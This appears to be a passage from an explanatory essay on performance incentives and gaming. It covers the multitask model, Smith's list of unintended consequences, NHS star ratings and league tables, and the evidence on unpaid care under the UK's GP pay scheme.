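A second measure also changes how much the school should pay for the first. Suppose again that a unit of curiosity is worth 1. With only the basic-skills exam, raising the pay rate by one unit adds 1.5 units of effort on basic skills and removes half a unit from each of the other two tasks. A unit of basic skills is worth 1 and costs the teacher a₁, so the gain and the loss balance when 1.5(1 − a₁) = 1, and the best rate is 0.33. If the school pays the same rate a on both exams, raising it by one unit adds one unit of effort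 to each tested task and removes one unit from curiosity. The gain and the loss now balance when 2(1 − a) = 1, so the best rate rises to 0.5.

Once writing is also rewarded, the bonus for basic skills can be stronger because it no longer draws the teacher away from an unpaid task. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general rule is that the harder it is to measure the tasks competing for an agent's attention, the weaker the case for rewarding any one of them. When writing can be measured better, a well-informed school will therefore reward both writing and basic skills more strongly. Both bonuses draw the teacher away from encouraging curiosity.

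In this example, the teacher's effort on curiosity falls to zero when the rate reaches 0.5, so a higher rate cannot displace any more of it. Above 0.5 the surplus rises again, reaching 2.67 at a rate of 1, the best the school can do with two exams when curiosity is worth 1. With a perfect measure of all three tasks and a rate of 1 on each, the teacher would put one unit of effort into every task and the surplus would be 3.00.

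### Jensen's objection

Michael Jensen, a financial economist, raised a different objection to multiple measures in 2001. He argued that nobody can maximise several things at once unless they always rise and fall together. A manager told to increase profits, market share and employee satisfaction, but not how to trade one off against another, cannot make a reasoned choice and in effect has no goal. Jensen was criticising stakeholder theory, the view that a company should serve its customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as its shareholders. He described the balanced scorecard as its managerial equivalent. In his view, a company should have one objective, its total long-run market value, and could use other measures to help managers understand how to increase it.

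The teacher's pay rates are the kind of trade-offs Jensen wanted. When the rates are equal, a unit of basic skills counts as much as a unit of writing. Without pay rates, she could put 1.25 units of effort into basic skills and 0.25 into writing, or the reverse, and she could defend either choice because neither is better on both subjects.

Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and “The Corporate Objective Revisited”*, replied to a similar argument by two other defenders of shareholder value, Anant Sundaram and Andrew Inkpen, who had written that having more than one objective would make governing a company difficult, if not impossible. Freeman and colleagues said the same of having only one. They argued that nobody can trace how a new plant in Indonesia will affect operations in Paris, and that managers who try to reduce everything to one number end up following the short-term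 share price. They also thought that managers who answer only to shareholders find it easier to excuse harm to everyone else, and pointed to the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, though they acknowledged that the shareholder view condemns what those companies' managers did.

Sundaram and Inkpen's rejoinder (2004) accused them of confusing "value" with "values" and of offering no alternative theory that evidence could support.

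Freeman and colleagues' reply is most convincing where the interests of different groups align. They believe this is normal in a successful business, since a group that keeps losing will leave. In the model's terms, they expect the tasks to be mostly complements, in which case a manager loses little by having no exact weights. They accept that conflicts arise, but leave the manager to resolve them by judgement, which the principal cannot easily check. Jensen's proposal has a gap too, because a board cannot observe a company's long-run value when it pays a bonus. It has to use a substitute such as the share price, and whatever the substitute misses becomes unmeasured work, even if the weights are clear. The school that pays 0.5 for each exam has told its teacher exactly how to trade basic skills against writing, but it still loses a third of its surplus if curiosity is worth 4.

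## What forms does gaming take?

The teacher who stops encouraging curiosity falsifies nothing and breaks no rule. Schemes in real institutions also go wrong in other ways, and the best-known list comes from Peter Smith, an economist at the University of York. In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, Smith (1995) drew on British public services to identify eight side effects that were likely to do harm, though he did not object to publishing the data.

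*The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) then looked for these effects in hospitals, through 41 interviews at eight NHS trusts, the organisations that ran hospitals, and at the authorities that funded and supervised them. Regional officials picked the trusts to cover a wide range of performance. The interviews show how people responded to indicators, but not how common each response was. Goddard and Smith's (2001) short guide for managers, *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*, added definitions and further examples.

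The table below groups the eight effects by what another measure could do about them, which is not how Smith arranged them.

| Effect | What happens | What another measure may do |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Staff concentrate on measured work and neglect the rest | Help, if it covers the neglected work |
| Suboptimisation | Staff pursue local objectives at the expense of the whole organisation | Help, if it covers the shared result |
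| Myopia | Staff pursue short-term results at the expense of long-term ones | Help, if it gives an early sign of long-term results |
| Measure fixation | Staff pursue the number instead of the objective behind it | Close one loophole and leave others |
| Gaming, in Smith's sense | Staff change their behaviour for strategic advantage, typically by holding back now to get an easier target later | Make holding back harder |
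| Misrepresentation | Staff manipulate data, so that reported and actual behaviour differ | Nothing |
| Misinterpretation | People who read the data draw the wrong conclusions | Make it worse |
| Ossification | Rigid measurement stops an organisation from changing | Make it worse, unless the measure leaves staff free to change methods |

Smith uses "gaming" in a much narrower sense than usual, for behavior that often involves lowering a score instead of raising it. "Holding back" is a clearer name for this.

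### Problems that another measure can reduce

Tunnel vision is another name for effort diversion. One health authority's finance director told Goddard and colleagues that a trust with ten indicators would perform on those ten and "not be too bothered about anything else". Staff often cited waiting times as the target that drew money and attention away from other work. At one authority, a senior employee spent most of the working day chasing the trust about individual patients who were close to the waiting-time limit. Goddard and Smith suggest offsetting tunnel vision with many measures that cover every relevant area, and accept that collecting the data will cost more. This works only for measurable areas.

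In Smith's example of suboptimisation, the government wanted local benefit offices to adopt new technology, but their managers resisted because retraining staff would have slowed the settlement of claims, on which the offices had targets. Similarly, hospitals with a target for shorter stays send patients home sooner, which creates extra work for family doctors and social services that does not appear in the hospital's figures. Making the hospital and social services jointly responsible for a measure could help where another measure of the hospital alone would not, though Smith warns that members of a team may then leave the effort to others.

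Myopia arises because results can take years to appear. Smith objected to a proposal to judge the police more by figures such as the share of reported crimes that led to a prosecution, because many outcomes of police work result from years of effort. Managers may also have left by the time the results appear. One chief executive in the York study had taken over a failing trust from a predecessor who left just before the trouble became visible. Measures of current activity can give an earlier signal, although staff can distort these too. A health department, for instance, can report vaccination rates without waiting for disease rates to fall.

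In measure fixation, unlike tunnel vision, staff do attend to the measured area, but only to improve the number. When the NHS required hospitals to see emergency patients within five minutes, some employed a "hello nurse", who greeted each patient in time and did nothing more. Also measuring the time until treatment begins would have made the greeting pointless. But a hospital can meet a treatment target without giving useful treatment, for example by counting a trivial procedure, so each added measure closes only the loopholes its designers anticipated.

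Holding back happens when this year's result sets next year's target. Smith describes a school head who could cut costs but knows that doing so will bring a tougher target. The head has to weigh this year's reward against lower rewards later, and can blame a poor result on local circumstances. The NHS efficiency index created this problem by requiring trusts to become more efficient each year. One trust in the York study started near the top of the table, saw little room for further gains, and planned to fall in the rankings so it could earn credit for improving later.

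Smith thought a range of indicators would make holding back harder, because managers would have to balance their results on all of them. He also suggested leaving managers unsure which indicator would count. The advantage of using several indicators shrinks if every new target also rises with past results, since managers then have a reason to hold back on each one. Comparing an organisation with similar ones, instead of with its own past, removes that reason, but someone then has to decide which organisations are similar.

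### Misrepresentation survives extra measures

Interviewees in the York study described several ways of "massaging" data, a term they preferred to "misrepresenting". Some counted a patient twice if one consultant referred the patient to another in the same hospital. Others left out clinics at which the consultant had been ill, so that the rest met the 30-minute waiting standard. The national return included only the first procedure recorded for each patient, so staff could lower the reported rate of an operation by listing it second if the NHS wanted to discourage it. Health authorities, which were supposed to check the trusts, sometimes colluded with them. One medical director refused a consultant's suggestion to boost the hospital's activity figures by admitting more emergency patients, because it was poor medicine and the hospital would be caught.

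An extra measure helps prevent these kinds of gaming only if the data come from someone with no stake in the result, as in an audit. A redundant measure can even lead people to invent data when there is no reward for success. One NHS trust had to classify patients' complaints differently for the authority that bought its services and for national NHS management. Its medical director suggested saving five hours by making up the national figures.

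These are interviewees' own accounts, but researchers have also found traces of altered data in hospital records. In 2009, New Zealand set a target for hospitals to deal with 95 per cent of emergency patients within six hours. Lines (2020), in *Games People Play*, describes a test by Tim Tenbensel and colleagues, who looked at visits recorded as lasting 360 to 369 minutes at four hospitals. If staff recorded times honestly, about a tenth of those visits should have been recorded as exactly 360 minutes. After the target came in, the share ranged from 11 to 38 per cent.

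### Problems that more measures can worsen

Even accurate data can mislead. A clinic where many patients miss their appointments may be badly run, or it may serve patients who find it hard to attend. Hospitals that treat sicker patients have higher death rates, so a table that doesn't adjust for this is unfair to them.

Statisticians can adjust for such differences, but the adjustment needs more data, which staff can also distort. New York State published death rates for heart surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients had been, and the rates fell. Some researchers credited publication. Goddard and colleagues report that others argued hospitals had begun to record more risk factors, which would lower the adjusted rates even if surgery had not improved. A third group found a similar fall in Massachusetts, which published no such figures.

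Each additional indicator needs its own adjustments, and a reader must decide how much weight to give it. One finance director in the York study thought there were already too many indicators, that nobody could do well on all of them, and that people would waste time trying to work out which was the "real" one.

Ossification occurs when a measure favours an existing way of working. The NHS encouraged gynaecology departments to treat more patients as day cases, which avoids an overnight stay. Newer techniques let doctors treat some of these patients as outpatients, without admitting them. A department that adopted those techniques could lose day cases and look worse. Every indicator tied to a current method adds a similar obstacle and needs revision when practice changes.

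Smith viewed ossification differently. A chart of remedies in Goddard and Smith's guide marks a small set of indicators as helpful against misinterpretation but harmful for ossification, which implies that adding indicators would reduce ossification. Both views can be right, depending on what the new indicator measures. A department that switched to outpatient treatment would get credit under a measure of how well patients recover, but a target for the use of operating theatres would give it another reason not to switch.

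### Smith's remedies and his diagnosis

Smith proposed ten remedies. He thought four would help in most situations: involving staff at all levels in designing the scheme, using indicators flexibly and not only for control, trying to quantify every objective, and constantly reviewing the scheme. Three more suit services with vague objectives or output that is hard to measure: surveys of user satisfaction, expert interpretation and careful audit of the data. The last three address specific problems. Longer careers in one organisation counter myopia, a small number of indicators counters misinterpretation, and targets that do not depend on past results counter holding back.

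Two of these remedies conflict, because an organisation that tries to quantify every objective will not have a small number of indicators. Smith recognised that some remedies have harmful side effects, and Goddard and Smith conclude that designers must judge which problem matters most in their own case.

He also described an alternative to measurement for services whose output is hard to measure and whose methods are poorly understood. Managers could give the indicators less weight and rely on values they share with staff, an approach the management scholar William Ouchi called "clan" control. The NHS had used a form of it for many years.

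Smith thought most indicator schemes would fail unless their designers took these problems seriously, because the schemes rested on inadequate models of production and control. The production model treats a public service like a simple factory that turns inputs into a clearly defined output, and a typical indicator is a ratio of the two, such as cost per pupil. But many public services have outputs that are hard to define, that several organisations produce together, and that take years to appear. The control model resembles a thermostat. Managers set a target, measure the gap and correct it. This assumes that the organisation controls the result and that staff will not change how they behave or report because they are measured.

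### Later tests and additions

Some of the early tests of the list were in schools. Van Thiel and Leeuw cite a 1997 survey by Fitz-Gibbon of 104 primary head teachers in the United Kingdom, whose written comments covered every item except ossification. Ossification may be hard for people within an institution to notice, because it consists of changes that did not happen.

*Dysfunctional Effects of League Tables* (Wiggins and Tymms, 2002) compared primary schools in England, where the government published test results, with schools in Scotland, where it did not. Staff at the English schools considered their indicators significantly more dysfunctional. The education magazine Tes reported in *League tables do ‘long-term harm’* that the study covered 54 schools, and that the English ones sidelined art and physical education and concentrated on children just below the expected level. Staff in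 both countries felt pressure to improve, which suggests that publication made the difference. However, the two school systems differ in other ways, and the findings rest on what staff reported.

Goddard and Smith added complacency to the list, after managers admitted they could do better but were content to stay in the middle of the rankings and out of the headlines. A target for yearly improvement would push them to do more but also give them a reason to hold back. *Unintended consequences of performance measurement in healthcare* (Mannion and Braithwaite, 2012) reviewed the evidence from the NHS and counted 20 harmful effects, including bullying, lower morale and political grandstanding.

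*Incentivizing performance in health care* (Li and Evans, 2022) keeps all eight of Smith's items but redefines gaming as manipulating behaviour to look like a better performer, for example by choosing easier patients. Gaming in Smith's sense usually meant managers trying to look no better than they had to. The paper also records unplanned benefits, such as improvements in unmeasured areas of care. In the multitask model's terms, measured and unmeasured care were complements in those cases.

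The most recent test comes from Italy, where the state, the regions and local organisations run the health service. For *The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems*, Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues (2026) interviewed regional executives and hospital and health authority directors, and held focus groups with 120 professionals. They report evidence for 19 of the 20 effects. That count is generous, because they describe two of the 19, overpaying and underpaying for performance, as virtually non-existent in Italy.

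They added "measurement overload" to the list. One director's organisation had 600 indicators from two national systems, a regional system and its own additions. Each level of government had a reason for its own indicators, but the hospitals had to deal with all of them. Another director complained that the region wanted more treatment, shorter waiting lists and fewer drug prescriptions, and that nobody could reconcile these aims. This is close to Jensen's objection to multiple goals without weights.

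### The performance paradox

Smith's list describes mostly what people do in response to a measure. Van Thiel and Leeuw were interested in what happens to the measure itself. They use the term "performance paradox", from a 1994 work by Meyer and Gupta, for a weak correlation between indicators and actual performance. Indicators tend to wear out, and Meyer and Gupta identified four causes:

- Performance improves until nearly everyone scores well, and the indicator no longer separates good from bad.
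- People learn what the indicator covers and direct their effort, or their manipulation, accordingly.
- Organisations replace poor performers with better ones, which narrows the differences that the indicator could detect.
- People ignore differences in performance that remain.

Only the second cause involves gaming or effort diversion. With the first and third, an indicator can lose its value because the scheme worked.

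An indicator can also make performance look worse than it is. The share of crimes that the Dutch police solved fell during the 1990s, although they arrested more offenders and the courts punished more of them. Wiebrens and Essers attributed the fall to changes in crime that the indicator handled badly, not to worse policing. Offences had become more violent, but the indicator counted serious and minor crimes alike. Offenders also acted in groups more often, as in vandalism, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average.

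Meyer and Gupta recommend using several indicators that do not rise and fall together, and changing the set over time. If two indicators always move together, the second adds little information, and if the set never changes, people have time to learn its gaps. Goddard and Smith warn, however, that frequent changes disrupt data collection and make it hard to follow performance from one year to the next. Van Thiel and Leeuw call for a balance between too many indicators and too few, but offer no method for finding it.

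## Did multi-target regimes improve English public services?

In the early 2000s, the government judged the National Health Service in England on a set of indicators and attached severe consequences to some of them. This scheme, known as star ratings, offers a rare chance to measure the effects of such a regime, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without it.

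### How the star ratings worked

From 2001, the Department of Health gave NHS trusts in England an annual score of zero to three stars. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that each score was based on about 50 targets. A few were key targets, and the rest made up a wider set of indicators that the department called a balanced scorecard. A trust that failed its key targets could get no stars, while three stars required good results on both sets. By the mid-2000s the scheme covered about 600 organisations, including hospitals and ambulance services.

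The government publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and their chief executives risked losing their jobs. Three-star trusts won "earned autonomy", which gave managers more freedom from central control. Bevan and Hood called this regime "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet production planning. In multitask terms, incentives were strong for the key targets, weaker for the scorecard and absent for everything else.

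Ambulance response times show how much the consequences of missing a target mattered. From 1996, ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40 per cent. The government kept the same target but changed the penalty for missing it by making it a key target for 2002–03. By the end of that year, even the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent.

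Other figures improved just as quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were using them. At the end of March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of waiting patients in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

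### What the figures could hide

Bevan and Hood argued that such a regime assumes that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole and that gaming stays at a tolerable level. When a trust reports that it has met a target, ministers cannot tell whether all its care is good. Staff may have neglected unmeasured care, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or altered the data.

Bevan and Hood drew on the history of Soviet planning to identify three ways in which targets go wrong. Ratchet effects are the holding back that Smith described. Threshold effects occur when every organisation faces the same fixed target, which gives those below it a reason to improve but lets those above it slip. Output distortions, as Bevan and Hood use the term, include both effort diversion and altered records. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another, since targets based on past results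 discourage slipping but encourage holding back, and a common target does the reverse.

The ambulance figures showed signs of both threshold effects and distortion. Trusts aimed to reach the 75 per cent target but not to exceed it. Critics alleged that some had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, which would speed up responses for most patients but slow them for rural ones. Government inspectors also found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In an unaltered record, the number of responses falls unevenly with time. The corrected records had a spike at eight minutes, which strongly suggests that staff had reclassified slightly slower responses as on time.

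The definition of a life-threatening emergency also varied. Some trusts put fewer than 10 per cent of emergency calls in the top category and others more than 50 per cent. Some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that fell into the top category.

Hospitals drafted extra staff into A&E departments and cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. A separate target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for emergency patients they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

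Patient surveys give an outside check on the official figures. In 2004–05, according to those figures, hospitals dealt with 96 per cent of A&E patients within four hours, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients reported this, up from 69 per cent two years earlier. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but the surveys suggest that the service got faster and that the official figures overstated how fast it had become.

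Planned care had similar problems. In 2002, auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 of them and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. In the most serious case of harm that Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients without falsifying data, by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number was probably higher. This is a case of effort diversion, though Bevan and Hood count it as gaming.

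The fifty targets did not cover the quality of treatment well. Bevan and Hood cite Rowan and colleagues, who found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care. A trust could have a dangerous service despite earning three stars, or an excellent one despite earning none.

Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the overall improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suspected that the government preferred not to look, since evidence of gaming would have cast doubt on its success.

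### England compared with Scotland

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) estimated the real effect of one of the key targets, the maximum wait for planned admission to hospital. The government cut the English limit in steps from 18 months in March 2001 to six months by December 2005. Scotland kept a 12-month limit until 2003, did not publish results for individual hospitals and put little pressure on managers.

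The economists compared the change in England with the change in Scotland, so that anything affecting both countries equally would cancel out. They used hospital records from April 1997 to March 2004 and left out 1999–2000, when the UK government handed Scottish health policy to a new Scottish administration. Before then, waits in the two countries had followed the same trend.

Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the 90th percentile, the wait that nine in ten patients did not exceed, fell by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer. Much of the 55-day difference arose because long waits grew longer in Scotland, so the estimate relies on the assumption that English waits would probably have done the same without targets. Waits also grew longer in Wales and Northern Ireland, which supports that assumption. In a companion paper, *Did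 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) found that the comparison was sensitive to whether they used published or unpublished data, but that English waits fell relative to Scottish ones in both.

Propper and colleagues then looked for harm elsewhere. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more planned patients than they would have on the Scottish trend, without sending them home sooner or admitting fewer emergencies. The share of all patients who died within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of 1.7 per cent. Among emergency patients with heart attacks, it fell by 2.1 points, from an average of 15.8 per cent.

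These differences could have had other causes, such as rising health spending, although the effect on waits remained after adjusting for spending. The economists so also compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless it treated them within three months. When that share was one percentage point higher, the hospital admitted almost 1 per cent more patients.

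It also suspended about 2 per cent more patients from its waiting list and removed nearly 3 per cent more. A suspension stopped the clock for a patient who was not ready for treatment or could not attend. Suspensions and removals could be legitimate, for example if a patient had already had the operation elsewhere, but they could also hide a wait that was about to break the limit. The pressure to meet the limit therefore led hospitals both to treat more patients and to take more out of the count.

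Propper and colleagues concluded that the suspensions and removals probably either reflected better list management or were too few to affect patients' health overall. They acknowledged that their health measures covered only people whom hospitals had treated. Death rates after admission would not include someone who was wrongly removed from a list and never had the operation, or the eye patients who lost their sight.

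### The four-hour target

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, studied the target that no A&E patient should wait more than four hours. They looked for signs of both gaming and effort substitution, their term for effort diversion, in data from all 155 hospital trusts in England. Waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and they found no evidence of the harms others had predicted.

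However, patients tended to leave A&E just before the deadline. Bevan and Hood cite a study of waiting times that found a peak at four hours, though less dramatic than the spike in the ambulance records. *Understanding Target-driven action in A&E performance using simulation* (Gunal and Pidd, 2009) modelled how two departments would perform if staff worked normally and compared the results with actual performance. The differences showed that some departments were taking special action to meet the target.

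A cluster like this can form in several ways. Staff may have changed the recorded times. They may have hurried to treat people who would otherwise have waited five hours, which is what the target was for. They may also have admitted patients who did not need a hospital bed, or left others waiting until the deadline approached.

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, measured the target's effects by comparing the actual pattern of waits, including the cluster at the deadline, with the smooth pattern expected without a deadline. They estimated that the policy cut affected patients' waits by 21 minutes, led doctors to admit more of them and treat them more intensively, and reduced mortality by 14 per cent.

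The target therefore distorted medical decisions, but patients were still better off. Gruber and colleagues attributed the fall in deaths mainly to shorter waits. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, they noted that mortality fell most in the patient groups whose waits fell most, but not in those whose admissions rose most. They did not treat this pattern as proof of causation.

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS trust, where patients suffered appalling neglect between 2005 and 2009. A public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis reported in 2013 that the trust's board had put waiting-time targets, a balanced budget and foundation trust status ahead of acceptable care. The government offered foundation status, which brought greater independence, to strong performers. In a study covered by the trade magazine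 National Health Executive, the health data company Dr Foster warned that an obsession with targets led hospitals to mask problems, but the magazine reported that wider access to hospital data had helped to identify failings such as those at Mid Staffordshire.

The inquiry is consistent with Kelman and Friedman, because an average across 155 trusts can show no harm even if care collapses at one of them. Evidence from a single hospital cannot establish that the target usually did damage, and the Mid Staffordshire board was also trying to save money.

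The evidence suggests that waits became shorter, though by less than the official figures showed, and that gaming accounted for some of the difference. Conditions were favourable, since patients cared about how long they waited and faster emergency care seems to have saved lives. Propper and colleagues also point out that extra money made it easier to reorganise services. With more staff, a hospital can treat targeted patients sooner without taking as much time from others. The harm that researchers and inspectors found was mostly in areas that general statistics cover poorly, such as follow-up appointments.

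These studies tested individual key targets. They do not show whether the wider scorecard protected other care, which was the reason for having one.

### The league tables of 2025

The government ended the star ratings in 2005, but in September 2025 it again began to rank every NHS trust in England. Under NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework*, each trust gets a score on every metric, and a lower score is better. The average of these scores places the trust in one of four segments, though a check on its finances can override the result. Separate tables for acute hospital trusts, ambulance services, and other trusts such as mental health services rank trusts by segment and then by average score. Trusts at the top may gain more freedom, and persistently poor performers can expect intervention.

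Under the star ratings, a trust that failed its key targets could not make up for it with good results elsewhere. NHS England's table averages the metrics, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. NHS England gives the example of a trust near the top whose results vary so widely that its true rank could be anywhere from 3rd to 90th.

The King's Fund, a health think tank, found no consistent relationship between a trust's rank on four-hour A&E waits and its rank on waits for planned treatment or cancer diagnosis. The separate metrics therefore have the variety that Meyer and Gupta recommended, but combining them into an overall rank loses most of it.

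The segments also create thresholds. Between the second and third quarters of 2025–26, 34 trusts changed segment, not counting eight that moved because of the financial override. NHS England warned that a trust near a boundary can change segment even if its score barely changes. Such a trust has a reason to work on whichever metric is easiest to improve, whether or not it matters most to patients.

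Most published assessments so far examine the design of the tables rather than their effects on care. In *New league tables of limited use to patients*, the Nuffield Trust objects that finances have too much influence on the rankings, and fears that a low rank will put off patients and staff. The Health Foundation's *Snakes and ladders* (2026) identifies flaws in how the tables are built. According to a digest by the TRFT Library & Knowledge Service (2026), a hospital library, the analysis finds five problems in the latest acute results and calls for a simpler and more consistent method. Patient Safety Learning (2026), a charity, summarised a July news report in which a critic predicted gaming rather than reporting it, saying that the tables had created "exactly the conditions in which gaming behaviour tends to emerge".

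The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judged in November that NHS performance had stabilised under the Labour government, but that competing demands made the service unlikely to meet any of its goals. This is weak evidence about the effect of the league tables, since they were introduced alongside other reforms and extra funding.

The fall in NHS waiting lists has revived the question of how much reported improvement comes from treating patients. The waiting list for planned care fell by 330,000 in Labour's first 18 months in office. A Sky News analysis, republished by the radio station Vibe 107.6, attributed nearly a fifth of the improvement to non-clinical activity, mainly "validation", in which staff remove entries that should not be on the list. The Department of Health and Social Care replied, in Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting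 lists*, that more than 85 per cent of removals followed direct care. It said that the NHS was completing 55,000 more cases a month than before and removing 13,500 more a month through validation. On the department's figures, too, validation accounts for about a fifth of the combined increase in completed cases and validation removals.

Validation is not gaming if it removes duplicates or people the NHS has already treated. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) reports that the share of patients who leave the list without a recorded reason has averaged 14 per cent since 2021, down from 17 per cent before the pandemic. However, the Nuffield Trust's *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down* notes that public data cannot show how many of these patients had been treated. The government has also paid trusts to check their lists, under a scheme separate from the league tables.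 According to a letter to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official statistics watchdog, it spent £32.5 million on this in 2025–26, but the department has no central count of the cases removed.

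## What happened to unpaid care under the UK's GP pay scheme?

The star ratings put pressure on hospital and ambulance managers. In the same years, the NHS began paying family doctors, or general practitioners (GPs), for how well they looked after patients with long-term illnesses. This scheme, the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), started across the UK in April 2004. It is closer to the teacher's bonus than the star ratings are, because part of a practice's income depended directly on its results. GPs also kept electronic records of much of the care that the scheme did not reward, so researchers could check whether that care had suffered.

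### How the scheme paid

GPs typically own the small practices they work in, which treat patients under contract to the NHS. *Record rewards* (Sutton, Elder and colleagues, 2008) describes the scheme's original rules. Each practice reported its performance on 146 indicators and could earn up to 1,050 points. The 76 clinical indicators covered ten chronic conditions, such as diabetes and asthma, and carried 57 per cent of the money. The other 70 covered practice organisation and patients' experience. An average practice received £75 for each point in the first year and £125 in the second.

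The scheme could supply up to a quarter of a practice's income. Participation was voluntary, but 99.6 per cent of GPs joined. Its designers included so many indicators partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few activities, which Smith called tunnel vision. A practice could earn 99 points for diabetes alone (Millett, Gray and colleagues, 2007, *Ethnic Disparities in Diabetes Management and Pay-for-Performance in the UK*). Fifty of them rewarded results, such as keeping patients' blood pressure below a set level. The rest rewarded tasks, such as screening patients' eyes or recording whether they smoked.

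Most clinical indicators measured the share of eligible patients who had received a given item of care. A practice earned nothing until that share passed a lower threshold, at first 25 per cent and later 40 per cent for most indicators. It then earned more points for each further patient, up to an upper threshold that was often 90 per cent. Recording the blood pressure of patients with hypertension (high blood pressure) every nine months was worth up to 20 points, or £2,500 to an average practice in the second year.

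A practice could also exclude patients from the count, for example because they were terminally ill, could not tolerate a drug or refused treatment. This protected patients from doctors who might have pressed unsuitable treatment on them, but it also let practices raise their scores without treating more patients.

### Forty-two activities before and after 2004

The NHS introduced the scheme everywhere at once, without a pilot, and had not routinely collected comparable data beforehand. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, therefore reconstructed the earlier record from a database of patients' notes. They took random samples of up to 4,500 patients from each of 148 English practices, 653,500 people in all.

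The study began with 428 indicators of good care from guidelines and other published sources. It excluded activities that were not every practice's job or were not recorded in the electronic notes, those for which the medical evidence or the coding had changed, and those that entered or left the scheme after its first year. The scheme paid for 23 of the remaining 42, including measuring cholesterol in patients with heart disease. The 19 unpaid activities included measuring cholesterol in patients with diseased leg arteries and prescribing bone-protecting drugs for osteoporosis.

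For each activity, the researchers calculated the share of relevant patients who received it in 2000–01, 2001–02 and 2002–03, and projected the trend forward. They left out 2003–04 because practices already knew by then what the scheme would reward. In that year, before any money was available, the share of stroke patients whose notes recorded whether they smoked rose from 35 to 64 per cent. The projections used a logit scale, on which a rising trend flattens as it approaches 100 per cent, and the researchers adjusted for changes in the number, age and sex of patients. The table shows how many percentage points actual care was above or below the projections.

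| Type of activity | Number of activities | Difference in 2004–05 | Difference in 2006–07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Paid prescribing | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | 9 | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | 10 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Paid care rose sharply in the first year and then levelled off. By the third year, 14 of the 23 paid activities were still above their projections and six were below. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices may have corrected their record-keeping in the first year, or reached the limit of what was achievable. Most practices had passed the upper threshold on most paid indicators within a year, so they had no financial reason to go further on those.

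Unpaid care as a whole stayed on its projected path in the first year. By the third, seven of the nine unpaid measurement activities and four of the ten unpaid prescribing activities had fallen below it. The average shortfall in measurement was 5.6 percentage points, so about one eligible patient in 18 missed a test they would have had if the earlier trend had continued. The prescribing shortfall was smaller, but there was less room for change. Four of the ten prescribing activities consisted of avoiding an unsuitable drug, and doctors were already doing this for more than 94 per cent of patients before the scheme began.

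These shortfalls are measured against a projected trend, and most unpaid care continued to improve. Doctors tested the blood glucose of 46 per cent of patients with hypertension in 2002–03 and 78 per cent in 2006–07, when the projection was 91 per cent. Results varied widely between activities. Prescribing for osteoporosis was 12.8 percentage points below its projection, while recording the weight of patients with osteoarthritis, also unpaid, was 11.6 points above.

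### The dispute over the projections

Wharam, Serumaga and Soumerai challenged these conclusions in an online response in the BMJ (2011). They argued that nobody could know what doctors would have done without the payments, given three baseline years and no control group. They thought improvement would probably have slowed anyway as rates rose. Doctors might also have come to see the paid activities as more important whether or not money was attached, and practices had a stronger reason to record paid work than unpaid work.

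Doran and his co-authors replied in August 2011. They agreed that a trial would have been better than introducing the scheme universally, but said that projecting earlier trends was the best method available once every practice had joined. Their projections were not straight lines, so they already allowed for some slowing. Laboratories mostly sent test results to practices' computers automatically, which left little room for differences in record-keeping. Guidelines recommended all 42 activities, and they argued that it would have been an extraordinary coincidence if doctors had changed their priorities for some other reason just as the payments began.

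The coincidence argument is strong, but it doesn't resolve a problem with the projections. The projected rate of glucose testing in patients with hypertension nearly doubles in four years. The researchers tested their method by using the first two years to predict the third and found only small errors, but predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting four. A modest slowdown unrelated to the scheme could account for much of the shortfall.

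Another response came from a GP who had worked under the scheme and strongly supported it. He called the unpaid activities a "motley collection" and asked why he should take the blood pressure of a young man who had come about a muscle injury. If he was right, little was lost when these activities fell behind. His objection fits some of them. Before the scheme, doctors tested thyroid function in fewer than 2 per cent of older women with depression, so few can have considered it routine. The objection is less convincing for osteoporosis drugs, which doctors already prescribed to nearly half of the relevant patients.

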